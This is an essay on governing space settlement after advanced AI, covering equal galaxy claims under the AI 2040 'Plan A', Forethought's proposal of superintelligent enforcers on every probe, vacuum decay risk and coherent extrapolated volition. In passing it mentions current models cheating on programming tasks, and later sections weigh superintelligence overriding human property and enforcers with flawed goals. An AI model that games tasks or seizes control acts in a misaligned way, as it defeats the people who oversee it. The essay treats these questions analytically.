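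The treaty also requires a state to keep its companies' space activities under "continuing supervision", and nobody can supervise a probe whose reports take years to arrive. Read strictly, this would forbid a company from sending a self-copying probe to another star. A looser reading might accept an AI on board as the supervisor, but the state would then be relying on the machine it was meant to supervise. In either case, the state would have to last for the whole voyage. At 1 per cent of light speed, reaching even the nearest star would take 420 years, about seven times as long as the treaty has existed.

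The meaning of benefit-sharing also depends on distance. A company can sell lunar metal on Earth and share the money, but almost nothing except information could usefully come back from another star. Beyond the communication boundary that Olson calculated, even information could not return. A rule for such places would have to divide the stars themselves, or the right to send probes to them. Dividing them among countries would look like the national appropriation that Article II forbids. Some proposals recommend giving shares to individuals, which raises much the same dispute about the ban as private mining does. Other proposals would postpone that dispute with a temporary agreement not to settle space.

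The settlers would have little standing under the treaties. The 1967 benefit clause covers "all countries", and the 1979 sharing rule covers the states that joined. People rebuilt at another star might count as part of "mankind", but AI systems probably would not, and neither group would have a country to make a claim on its behalf.

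## Giving every person a share of the galaxies

If the stars have to be divided, the simplest egalitarian rule is to give everyone an equal claim. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes such a plan. Its main storyline, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China put nearly all AI chips under mutual inspection, and nobody builds a superintelligence until 2040.

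The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that superintelligences and human governments would then work out the best future for humanity among the stars. The team put this material in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because it worried that policymakers in Washington would be put off by a discussion of which auction should decide who gets how many galaxies.

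### The terms of the plan

Readers have debated the terms on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. As they describe the plan, delegates negotiate a cosmic treaty that gives everyone claims on resources in space. One commenter put each person's claim at about a ten-billionth of everything within reach. Owners may sell their claims; the planners considered requiring a wait first, but thought even this was somewhat paternalistic. They also discuss reserving a tenth of the resources for people who have behaved altruistically, and releasing resources in stages: a tenth at once, a tenth after a century, a tenth after a millennium, and so on.

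Some rights would apply everywhere, including bans on slavery and torture. Forethought notes that the supplement suggests putting an AI enforcer on every probe to protect property.

The planners openly accept that people who were rich before AGI would end up with much more of space than everyone else, because people could trade their claims for assets on Earth. The rest could become a permanent underclass, although a rich one by the standards of 2026.

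The planners expect that even an advanced superintelligence might need some time to work out the exact limits of the ban on torture, including which experiences count as bad and whether anything excuses them, such as being necessary for a very good life. One commenter asked why the delegates don't have their AI systems settle the rest of ethics too, before negotiating. The AI Futures Project replied that it is basically right to hand such questions to AI, and that it had sketched a treaty to make the outcome concrete. It agreed that AI systems may not become good at philosophy by default, and wished it had thought about this more carefully.

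### How equal claims become unequal

Trade could undo an equal division of the galaxies. An informal estimate from 2026 puts the matter within reach at about 20 billion Milky Ways and all the assets on Earth at about $500 trillion. Divided equally among 8 billion people, each person would get the equivalent of 2.5 Milky Ways and $62,500.

Imagine a village of 100 people with the same averages. Everyone has a claim to 2.5 galaxies. Of all other assets, the richest villager owns 40 per cent, the next 49 own 58 per cent between them, and the poorest 50 own 2 per cent, or $2,500 each. Suppose everyone wants to hold the same fraction, a, of their total wealth in galaxies. After trading, each person's share of the galaxies equals their share of total wealth, which is

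a · (equal share) + (1 − a) · (share of other assets).

If people care little about distant galaxies (a is small), galaxies are cheap and their ownership follows the old distribution of wealth. The equal claims matter more when people care a great deal, because galaxies are then expensive.

By this estimate, a galaxy would probably cost between $250 and $25,000. At $25,000 each, all the galaxies together would cost as much as everything else people own. The last column of the table shows a price nineteen times higher than that.

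| Galaxies held per person | No sales | $250 each (a = 1%) | $25,000 each (a = 50%) | $475,000 each (a = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest villager | 2.5 | 99 | 51 | 7.4 |
| Middle 49 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Poorest 50 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

The richest villager ends up with 800 times as much of the universe as one of the poorest at $250, and about three times as much at $475,000. One commenter expected something like the second result, arguing that giving everyone a piece of the universe would create so much new wealth that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. This is right if people value their claims highly from the start.

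Ownership may not stay widely spread even if everyone starts with a share. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the country's industry. A claim on a galaxy that nobody can visit for millions of years would be even harder to value than a share in a company.

### Claims that nobody can sell

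One LessWrong critic of the plan would make the claims inalienable, meaning that owners could not transfer them, even indirectly by using a claim as security for a loan or leasing it for a thousand years. Many countries already forbid the sale of organs, and Americans cannot sign over their Social Security benefits.

The obvious objection to a ban is that it blocks trades that both sides want. In the village, this loss depends on the price. At $250 a galaxy, one of the poorest villagers would sell 95 per cent of her claim for $594. At $25,000 she would sell about half of it for $30,000, twelve times what she owned before. So when claims are cheap, a ban preserves more of her claim and denies her less money. A waiting period would also help prevent cheap sales if people used the time to learn what their claims were worth.

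The critic answers that the law already stops people from selling their own future, for example by selling themselves into slavery. That comparison fits someone's only means of survival better than a spare galaxy. A narrower rule could protect a minimum holding and let people trade the rest.

A ban might also leave much of space unused. The critic doubts this, since an owner could at least mine a claim and send the output to Earth. That might work for an asteroid, but hardly for another galaxy, since most owners would have to send somebody or something to live there in order to use it.

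Enforcing the ban would be difficult too. A rich buyer could leave a galaxy in its owner's name and pay her to run it exactly as he wished. To stop this, a court would have to distinguish disguised sales from ordinary contracts for advice or labour.

### Whether a larger share buys a longer life

The critic thinks cosmic inequality would affect how long people live as well as how much luxury they have. A thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and a person living as software could convert energy into years of experience. A second thousand years might add about as much to someone's life as the first thousand, whereas a second mansion adds much less than the first. On this view, the owner of one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed when AGI arrived. The critic compares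 this with rich countries today, where people seldom starve but still die because they cannot get medicine or housing.

The argument works better for stars in one galaxy than for separate galaxies. Someone who owned a thousand scattered galaxies, most of which would eventually lose contact with one another, could not gather their energy in one place unless machines moved it early, which would take a lot of resources. She could instead live as a separate copy in each galaxy, with each copy living about as long as someone who owned one galaxy. This amounts to a longer life only if she counts her copies' years as her own.

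The reasoning is physically sound within one galaxy, provided people live as software and keep wanting to live longer. Both conditions are conjectures about people who would already have lived for billions of years.

### The rush before AI arrives

A permanent division would also encourage people to take reckless bets, cut corners and fight safety rules that might delay the reward, because they would expect to keep forever whatever they held when AGI arrived. The critic sees the beginnings of this in popular talk of how to "escape the permanent underclass".

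The planners share part of this worry. They warn that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the crucial years competing for power when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. Equal claims are meant to prevent that. But if people can sell their claims cheaply, money made before AGI still buys galaxies afterwards, so much of the incentive remains. In the village, an extra $25,000 buys a hundred galaxies at the lowest price, one if galaxies cost $25,000 each, and none if sales are banned.

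The tenth reserved for altruists should encourage generosity. The critic doubts that it would do much, since people who fear being left behind tend to accumulate wealth, and those who sought the prize would learn to look altruistic. Judges would have to compare a nurse with someone who gave away a fortune, and a mistake would last as long as the property right. The critic considers this one of the least likely parts of the plan.

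### Leaving most of space for later

Dividing space early also means dividing it before we know what is there. *Carving up the future* recounts that Spain and Portugal agreed on a line splitting the Americas between them within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493. They had no maps of the land they were dividing, and Columbus believed he had reached Asia. The line is the reason Brazilians speak Portuguese. The people already living in the Americas had no part in the agreement, and other European powers later ignored it.

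The planners' staged release would let later decisions draw on better knowledge, and the critic proposes staging it by distance. Humanity would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now. A later competition or civic process would assign the shell between 1,000 and 2,000 light years, then the next shell, and so on. If politics required the first allocation to reflect existing wealth, the more distant shells would still be unallocated.

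The first allocation would be small by cosmic standards. There are on the order of ten million stars within 1,000 light years, so about 800 people would have to share each one. Even so, each person's part would supply billions of times the power that all of humanity uses today. If matter were evenly spread, the second shell would have 7 times the volume of the first region and the tenth shell 271 times, so almost everything would remain undecided. (The Milky Way is a thin disc, so the shells inside it grow more slowly.)

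Later rounds could correct the mistakes of earlier ones and include people born in between. But someone who had used a first share to become far more intelligent might win every later competition, so the critic would adjust the rules to keep the rounds fair. A civic process would also slow down with distance, because a vote from an owner 50,000 light years away would take 50,000 years to arrive.

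Waiting also reduces the number of galaxies that can be reached. If each interval in the planners' schedule were ten times as long as the one before, they would release the last tenth after ten billion years. By then, most of the galaxies now within reach would be out of range. To keep them available, machines would have to settle them long before anyone owned them and hold them in trust, and somebody would have to keep squatters out until then.

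### Copies and children

Every new round that gives each person an equal share also rewards people for making copies of themselves. If 10 billion people were due to share a round, and one of them made 10 billion copies of herself the day before, she and her copies would get about half of it. Another commenter on LessWrong expected such copying to break the scheme easily.

The critic would count all copies of one person as a single claimant. This removes the reward for copying oneself, but it is unfair to copies who have grown apart, just as it would be unfair to give the copied voter and her duplicates a single vote. It also doesn't stop people from having children very quickly and raising them to share their aims. The critic replies that forcing values on one's children could violate the plan's universal rights. That would cover an AI that rewrote a child's mind, but ordinary upbringing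 also passes on values, and no treaty is likely to ban it.

A stricter solution is to fix the list of claimants permanently at the first round and let shares pass only by gift or inheritance. Nobody would then gain a larger share by copying themselves or having children. But everyone born later would depend on the generosity of someone on the list, which is close to the hereditary inequality that the later rounds are supposed to prevent. Equal shares are hard to combine with an open list of claimants once people can create more people at will.

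### Whether governments would agree

The planners and the critic agree that mainstream politicians won't consider large-scale redistribution of wealth. The critic replies that neither a ban on sales nor a staged release takes anything from anyone, because nobody owns the galaxies yet. That gives both policies an advantage over a tax on fortunes, but people who expected to buy galaxies would still lose an opportunity and would probably lobby to keep it.

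Another commenter thought politics might change. People now defend inequality by saying that it rewards work and talent, or that markets need it. Neither defence would be convincing once AI did all the work. Many people also oppose redistribution because they hope to become rich, and that hope would fade if nobody could earn a fortune by working.

A less hopeful reply was that property gives its owners power. The rich can pay for laws that help them take more, so a tolerable gap keeps widening unless society remains equal enough to stop it. This would also threaten the ban on sales, since the richest people would have the motive and the means to repeal it. The critic of Plan A concedes that the plan describes a better future than at least 95 per cent of expected outcomes, and objects mainly to treating a permanent underclass as acceptable.

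### What owners do with their share

Even an equal division would give large parts of the universe to people with rigid beliefs. One commenter pointed out that religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics make up a large part of humanity, and doubted that giving them galaxies is a good idea. Bans on slavery and torture would stop the worst abuses, but the commenter argued that much of the potential good in those places would still be lost.

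A defender of the plan argued on liberal grounds that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over whose beliefs will fill the universe, with no assurance that the winner would be better than a liberal order. Europeans once fought wars over religion, each side convinced that tolerating the other meant tolerating evil, and found that tolerance worked better than the alternatives they had tried. The treaty might also guarantee a right to leave. Dogmatic settlers would probably change their dogma within a few hundred or a few thousand years.

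That last point depends on values drifting, which AI might prevent. Another commenter replied that as soon as a believer can tell an AI assistant to keep him faithful, someone will do it, and others will follow to prove their loyalty. The defender thought few would choose this, and suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. A ban on brainwashing would help too, but the defender admitted it would be hard to define.

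The objection is stronger for people born into a believer's galaxy. Unlike a believer who freezes his own mind, they never consented, and they may never learn that there is anywhere else to go. The right to leave is also worth little when the nearest large galaxy would take millions of years to reach. Some commenters would avoid the problem by having AI act on what people would want after long reflection, instead of letting each owner decide.

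The larger difficulty for spreading equality is the number of people who would live in these galaxies. Ten billion owners might each have an equal share, while trillions of later inhabitants in each share had no vote, no property and no claim on their landlord. Those inhabitants would not be slaves under a narrow definition, but whether they had equal standing would depend on what the plan's universal rights include.

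### Whether property would survive superintelligence

All of this assumes that a superintelligence would respect human claims, which Simon Lermen thinks is very unlikely. In *On Owning Galaxies*, he criticizes the belief that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies, but most of his reasons also apply to equal claims.

He argues that property always rests on somebody's power to defend it. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, but the Spanish were militarily stronger and took it. A superintelligence would be far more powerful than any government, and a claim on a galaxy would be only an entry in a database. Even an AI that respected contracts could talk people into signing everything away. If there were many superintelligences, they might respect one another's property, as states do, but not that of humans.

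Alexander replied in the comments that nobody gets anything if AI has hostile goals, so the question matters only if it doesn't. He thinks AI could plausibly be aligned the way companies now attempt, with models that obey the law and follow a written specification for their behavior. The people in charge during the transition would mostly be rich and invested in the existing order, and nobody would have time to replace it, so money and property could carry over. He defends this as one possibility among many.

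Others in the thread objected that current models cheat on programming tasks despite their specifications, and that a document written for chatbots may not govern a superintelligence. One pointed out that technological upheavals often bring new elites to power, so whoever oversaw the AI might push the old owners aside. The essay *Dos Capital* argues that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will earn the best returns and end up with all of it. A galaxy owner could lose everything this way through sales alone, which is another reason to make claims inalienable.

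Plan A assumes an answer to most of this. According to *Introducing Plan A*, governments would give AI ultimate control of things like nuclear weapons only once they were very certain it was fully aligned, and superintelligence would come afterwards. Lermen's argument about power is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that the world will reach the plan's starting point, and less a reason to think the plan would fail from there.

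His remaining argument, which applies even in that favourable case, is that an AI that truly cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over. This threatens company shares more than equal claims, which do not depend on who was rich at the time. But once people had traded their claims, ownership of the galaxies could come to match the old distribution of wealth, and the AI would have the same reason to overturn it. A later human government might do so too. The informal estimate behind the village example bases its lowest price on this risk, reasoning that if galaxies sold for much less than $250, whoever held power a thousand years later would probably declare the sale unfair and cancel it.

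## An AI enforcer on every probe

Somebody would have to enforce the claims to distant galaxies allocated under Plan A. On Earth, police and courts protect property largely by punishing offenders. Forethought argued in August 2026 that punishment would fail across interstellar distances, and proposed putting a superintelligent AI in every settled star system to prevent certain acts. Forethought calls this AI a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

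### Punishment across millions of light years

The threat of retaliation from another galaxy would deter hardly anyone, because it would be slow and doubtful. If a colony in Andromeda conquered its neighbour, it would have at least five million years to use and fortify what it took before a fleet from the Milky Way could respond. Colonies in other galaxies would also rather strengthen their own defences and leave others to send a fleet.

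History gives little reassurance that control would hold over interstellar distances. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time it took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long, and one to Andromeda ten million times as long. Nobody knows how fast control weakens as the delay grows.

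If defence is dominant, most colonies would have little to fear from conquest. But a single colony could still do irreversible harm by starting a wasteful race for territory, of the kind Hanson described, by destroying whole galaxies, or by creating suffering many orders of magnitude worse than today's factory farming. Forethought considers it a statistical certainty that some colony would eventually start such a race or cause such suffering, because colonies in billions of galaxies would be drifting away from their parent cultures. It does not extend this claim to destroying galaxies, which may be physically impossible.

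### Dangers that grow with the number of colonies

Jordan Stone argued for taking that second harm seriously in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). Some of the dangers Stone lists are weapons, such as self-copying probes that build lasers and fire at any planet with signs of technology. Others could be accidents, such as one involving strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might turn ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Stone gives strange matter a 20 per cent chance of being possible, and suspects that the list contains less than half of the real dangers.

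Settling more planets protects a civilisation from local disasters, since the other planets survive. It does not protect against a disaster that spreads everywhere, and each new colony is another place where one could start. Ord illustrated this in a comment on the post with a model in which each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. The civilisation's risk of destruction per century is about 10 per cent with one planet and about 1 per cent with two, because both would have to fail in the same century. The risk is lowest with six planets, at around seven in a million. Beyond that, each new planet adds more danger than safety, and with a million planets the risk is 63 per cent. Ord chose the inputs arbitrarily, but the risk would also fall and then rise with many other inputs.

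Stone concludes that if such dangers exist, one of them will almost certainly strike eventually. One commenter compared this to tossing a coin that might have two heads, in which case no number of tosses will produce a tail. Likewise, if nothing can destroy a galaxy, settling more stars will not make its destruction possible. The overall risk therefore cannot exceed the chance that at least one of the dangers is real. Stone later put the chance that such dangers are real and able to destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent, an estimate that varied from day to day.

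Another commenter found the listed weapons less frightening than Stone did. To hit something light years away, an attacker has to concentrate energy on a tiny spot, and the target can avoid being hit by moving unpredictably. Stone first expected attackers to have the advantage in wars between stars but later leaned towards thinking defenders would.

Dodging would not help against vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if it isn't, a large enough bubble of the lower state would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In *Destroying the universe*, Damon Binder puts the chance that a lower state exists at about 90 per cent, but the chance that an advanced civilisation could set off the decay at only about 25 per cent. One method would take less than a kilojoule, which a kettle uses in under a second, but it would require a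 large number of Higgs bosons to converge in one exact pattern, and Binder finds no workable way to arrange this. Another method would use tiny black holes, if they trigger decay at all. Making one by colliding two particles with existing methods would require an accelerator almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Binder's percentages are personal estimates, and most of the 25 per cent comes from theories of quantum gravity that nobody can yet test.

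Binder also models how much a decay would destroy if settlers spread from Earth at the speed of light and some galaxies set it off as soon as people arrived. A galaxy is lost if the settlers' trip to the trigger and the bubble's trip from there can both finish before the expansion of space puts the galaxy out of reach. In this model, a galaxy survives with probability

exp[−N(1 − r²)/8],

where N is the expected number of galaxies that trigger decay and r is the galaxy's distance from Earth, as a fraction of the farthest distance anyone can reach. If N is 1, the average loss is about 5 per cent of all settled galaxies. If N is 10 it is 36 per cent, and if N is 100 it is 88 per cent. A trigger close to home at the start would be far worse than average, because its bubble would have time to follow the settlers almost everywhere.

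### What the enforcer would do

Under Forethought's plan, every probe that leaves the solar system carries an enforcer. Very slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves could safely go without one, though nobody yet knows the exact threshold. Sending the enforcers later would be unwise, because a rogue colony with a head start might outrun or overpower them.

After arrival, the enforcer keeps what Forethought calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could defeat everyone else in the system. To stay ahead, it may have to monitor the growth of local industry and the creation of new superintelligences. Any new superintelligence must either share the enforcer's aims or lack the means to interfere with it.

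The enforcer allows a probe to leave only if it carries a copy of the enforcer, so each generation of colonies passes the rules on to the next. It also stops launches that break any limits people have set on racing. Within the colony, the enforcer or a delegate it trusts probably has to audit how people use computing power and other resources, since settlers could use them to do one of the forbidden things. Otherwise, settlers govern themselves as they like.

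A legitimate authority could update the rules by sending a message to all the enforcers, for example if everyone voted for a new prohibition or somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe. But someone in Andromeda could make the same discovery before a warning from the Milky Way arrived, and the two galaxies would live under different laws until it did. Colonies beyond the communication boundary could never receive an update. Forethought hopes that scientists will find nearly all the ways to destroy the universe before expansion begins, so that urgent updates are unnecessary.

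The enforcers could also switch themselves off once settlers have reached every available star and the galaxies have drifted out of contact, because a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to the others. Forethought thinks most people might live after that point, so only a small fraction would ever live under surveillance. But nothing would then prevent astronomical suffering within a galaxy.

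### How reliable the enforcers must be

Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across every colony and the whole future, to be well below one. Suppose there are ten billion settled systems, and each enforcer has the same chance p of ever failing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − p)^(10¹⁰) ≈ 1 − e^(−p · 10¹⁰).

| Chance that one enforcer ever fails | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
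|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | Practically certain |
| 1 in a billion | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 | 1% |

Keeping the overall risk near 1 per cent therefore requires a failure chance of about one in 10¹² for each system over the enforcer's whole working life. If it runs for a billion years, the yearly chance has to be about one in 10²¹.

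Random hardware damage would not be the main obstacle. If ten billion colonies each kept five copies of a founding mind, as in the earlier example, about a hundred colonies would lose all five in a billion years. With seven copies each, the chance that even one colony would lose them all would be about 0.035 per cent.

As with the five copies, the calculation fails if the enforcers share a fault. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the common design has a weakness settlers can exploit, the overall risk cannot fall below 2 per cent. Settlers in ten billion systems would have an enormous number of chances to find it, and whoever did could broadcast the method at the speed of light, as fast as any repair could travel. The fault might also be in the enforcers' goals. The colonies would then be worse off than with no enforcers, because each would contain a hostile machine that nobody could defeat.

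Forethought suggests using very different designs to enforce the same rules, but notes that this creates another problem. The next table assumes each design has an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw.

| Number of designs | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that all are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 18% | 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| 100 | 87% | Practically zero |

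Having many designs is safer if a failure causes suffering only in its own star system, because one flaw then affects only a fraction of the colonies. But if a failure can set off vacuum decay, adding designs raises the risk, because a single flawed design may be enough to destroy much of the universe.

A colony could ease this conflict by carrying three enforcers of different designs and letting them act only when at least two agree. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least two of the designs are flawed is about 0.12 per cent. But this works only if a flawed enforcer cannot overpower the other two. The flaws would also have to be independent, which is doubtful if the same people or AI systems designed all three.

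### Enforcing agreements between distant settlements

Trade between galaxies is subject to the same delays as punishment. In Forethought's example, Earl lives on Earth and Andy in Andromeda. Earl agrees to spend resources on hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, which Andy values. In return, Andy agrees to run copies of Earl on his computers. From a distance, a computer running hedonium may look just like one running Earls, so Earl cannot easily check which one Andy is running. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out only after he has kept the deal for more than two million years. He can stop then, but he cannot recover what he has spent, and his warning may take even longer to reach Andy's other trading partners.

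An enforcer at each end could make the bargain binding. Andy's enforcer would inspect his computers and compel him to run the copies, and Earl's would do the same on Earth. Earl would only need to trust that the machine in Andromeda was a faithful copy of a design he knew. If he and Andy signed before Andy left, they could also avoid millions of years of negotiation.

Egalitarians could use such contracts to spread their values by consent. A colony that cared about equal standing could offer a distant colony something it wanted, such as hedonium, in exchange for giving every inhabitant a vote. The egalitarians would need something to offer, and the distant colony's rulers would have to agree. The inhabitants who most needed the vote would probably have no part in the negotiation.

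### Forethought's own objections

The plan is a form of value lock-in, and Forethought says it is glad that no past government could fix its laws forever. A code that was too broad and hard to change could prevent moral progress. For example, a code from 1800 that protected property might have protected slave ownership. If the code were too narrow, rogue colonies would find ways around it, and if it were too easy to change, they might rewrite it. Forethought would settle the final version only after careful reflection. It argues that its plan may involve close to the least lock-in needed to prevent catastrophe, and less than filling space with hedonium or letting a wise AI make every important decision.

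Surveillance could also make life worse for people who value privacy or self-government. Forethought expects an enforcer might have to watch every large industrial facility in its system, but hopes it would not need to watch each individual. That hope may be optimistic for settlers who live as software, because an auditor that checks whether a large computer contains suffering minds has to learn a good deal about the minds on it, including those of people doing no harm.

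Forethought says no government should have this power today, because technology for finding terrorists can also find political dissidents. It expects engineers will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably do one precisely defined task and nothing else. For example, such a system might report whether a factory was building a banned weapon and keep everything else secret. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan if strong guarantees that the enforcers would enforce only the narrow code turn out to be impossible.

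That condition is easier to meet for some rules than for others. A proof can show that a machine follows its specification, but not that the specification is right. "No probe leaves without a copy of the enforcer" is a fairly precise rule. A ban on astronomical suffering is much less precise, because it requires a theory of which physical processes involve suffering and how to add that suffering up. The guarantee would probably be weakest for this ban, which may be the most important of the three to people who fear suffering risks.

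In a comment on Stone's post, Ord suggested ways to make fewer colonies dangerous. Some could have no inhabitants, and others could choose a simple, low-technology life. People could also live in virtual worlds run by machines that gave them no way to affect anything outside. Each option would give an enforcer less to watch for, but something would still have to stop a low-technology colony from redeveloping advanced technology.

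### Whether the code spreads fairness or keeps the peace

The code would provide a limited kind of fairness between star systems. The same rules would bind every colony, and a fast or powerful group could not take what belonged to a slower one. Groups would also lose much less by helping the worst off once the race ended. But the enforcers would protect whatever division of space existed when the probes left, even an unequal one.

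Inside a colony, the code requires almost nothing. If a galaxy's owner gave its residents no vote and no property, the enforcer would not intervene unless their suffering was astronomical. If the residents revolted, the enforcer's response would depend on what "property" means. The passage in the AI 2040 supplement that suggested the idea is about stopping colonies from seizing resources that belong to others in space. On that reading, the enforcer would stay out as long as nobody threatened it. If the code also covers property within a colony, the enforcer would have to side with the owner, so the residents could never win.

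Forethought intends the enforcers to support many systems of government, so people could add equal standing to the code. Adding it would strengthen every objection to the plan. To prevent slavery, an enforcer would have to look inside homes and small private computers as well as large factories. It would also need a fixed answer to whether copies are people, and a mistake in it would be very hard to correct once the probes had left.

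Taxation is the part of the plan that could most directly move resources to the worst off. Forethought marks it "maybe" and suggests spending the money on public goods, such as research or defence against aliens, but doesn't mention payments to the poor.

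## Spreading what humanity would want on reflection

Somebody would have to decide what went into an enforcer's code, and a mistake could last for billions of years. People could give an AI the goal of working out what they would want after much more thought, rather than locking in today's opinions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes the best-known proposal of this kind. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what humanity would want if it knew more, thought better and had reflected longer, to the extent that those wishes agree. Under this plan, equality would spread through space only if it were among those wishes.

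### How the AI would idealise people's wishes

The AI would start from the minds of everyone alive, about six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote. It would model them and predict how their wishes would change if they knew more, could think longer and better, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together.

In his running example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this would give him box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. If the AI could see that Fred's real motive was hatred, and that Fred believed hatred never justifies killing, it would not count the murder as something Fred wants.

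Yudkowsky names three things that make a prediction of what humanity would want on reflection less reliable. Spread means the prediction could come out several ways. Muddle means the wishes contradict themselves, as when someone wants a banana only until he gets one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person who supposedly has it. Yudkowsky argues that the AI should give a wish less influence as any of these increases. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should ask its programmers or shut down rather than guess.

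Nobody knows how to build this. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the reference site Arbital, describes it as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. It recommends starting with a system that does one limited task and removes the immediate danger.

The models of people would also be hard to send into space. Based on the storage figures given earlier, a full record of eight billion brains would take about eight tonnes of DNA, while the self-copying part of a probe in the 2013 plan weighs 30 grams. Probes would probably have to carry the AI's conclusions or a much rougher model of humanity instead.

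### What happens where wishes conflict

CEV takes account of how strong and how clear people's wishes are, so a firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might override a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Where wishes do not cohere, the AI does not intervene. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, so the AI would prevent this, but people might never agree about pizza toppings, so it would let them choose their own.

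Prohibitions need less agreement than commands. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. In space, modest agreement might be enough to forbid colonies from creating minds that suffer, but an order to share every star's energy equally would need much more.

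He expects reflection to reveal more agreement than politics does. Better knowledge would end disputes that rest on factual mistakes. Enemies' wishes to harm each other also tend to cancel out, while wishes for everyone to do well add up. This is a reason for hope, but he offers no evidence about how much agreement there would be.

Yudkowsky revised part of the plan within days of writing it and left the change visible in the text. He decided that the rules about conflict were one possible way to run a society, and not necessarily part of the starting program. The program's main job is to work out what procedure humanity would want and then replace itself with that procedure, which might not involve predicting wishes. Colonies that kept rewriting their systems after losing contact could end up with very different rules. This would not count as value drift if the founders had endorsed the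 process, but it would not spread one set of values either.

### Why everyone alive would start with an equal say

Yudkowsky argues that programmers have no special right to decide for everyone else. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a moral mistake. They and an American could not persuade each other to switch values, but each could advise the other to distrust their present opinions and include the whole world. Anyone who would give that advice has a reason to follow it. The essay *What I Think, If Not Why* similarly holds that well-meaning designers do not put their own values directly into the AI.

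Equal weighting is also easier to agree on in advance. If Alice wants the AI to follow only her idealised wishes, she has to convince Carol and Dennis that her wishes will match theirs better than Bob's would. Arbital argues that including everyone is the obvious option for them all to settle on. It compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree that experiments should decide it.

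In an online discussion of what superintelligence could do with the universe, a defender of CEV argued that giving everyone equal weight is simple and unlikely to start a quarrel, and that a process that began this way could later choose a more sophisticated weighting. The defender even expected that starting from one person's brain would give the same final answer as starting from everyone's, because that person would choose to consult the others and the universe has enough resources to soon satisfy any selfish wishes. This may be true of generous people, but a process that started from a tyrant's brain might never consult anybody.

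The main alternative is to give wise and kind people more weight. Yudkowsky objects that somebody would have to define wisdom, and whoever did so would be taking over the world by proxy. The wisest people alive may also not be wise enough. If the AI has to improve on even their judgement, it could just as well improve on everybody's.

None of this gives governments a reason to obey. Another participant in the discussion asked why people would accept the result even if an AI could calculate it. The theory doesn't explain why a country would accept the result if it expected to win by ignoring it.

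### Three groups and the galaxies

Suppose the AI finishes its predictions and finds three groups. The Sharers want every colony to divide its energy equally among its inhabitants. The Owners want people to keep whatever they earn. The Wardens want galaxies left wild. On reflection, all three would forbid slavery. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much each group would value each way of using all the galaxies.

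| | Share of humanity | Equal shares | Free ownership | Left wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers | 40% | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Owners | 35% | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Wardens | 25% | 20 | 0 | 100 |

If the AI acts **only on the agreement**, it bans slavery everywhere and does nothing else. No group has to live under another's rules, but nobody has decided who gets the galaxies. The galaxies would go to the fastest group in an open race, so the three groups would also need to agree on a way to settle their disagreements.

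Under **majority rule**, equal shares beat free ownership by 65 per cent to 35, because the Wardens slightly prefer equal shares. Equal shares also beat wilderness by 75 per cent to 25. Every galaxy therefore becomes egalitarian, although only 40 per cent of people care much about that. If the Wardens had slightly preferred free ownership, every galaxy would have adopted it instead.

If the AI divides the galaxies in proportion to each group's size, the Sharers run 40 per cent of them, the Owners 35 per cent and the Wardens 25 per cent. Each group also gets a little value from some of the others' galaxies.

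| Value to each group | Majority rule | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Sharers | 100 | 47 |
| Owners | 20 | 43 |
| Wardens | 20 | 33 |
| Average person | 52 | 42 |

Majority rule gives the higher average, but division does more for the group that fares worst. People who prioritize the worse off would therefore choose division here, even though it leaves most galaxies without equal shares. Egalitarians who care most about equality within the colonies would choose majority rule.

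### Whether people would converge

Division would be unnecessary if everyone came to want the same thing. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that this is unlikely. It assumes that the best futures are a narrow target, so getting even one important question wrong could lose most of the possible value. Convergence would lead to such a future only if most people with power reached the right moral view and wanted to act on it.

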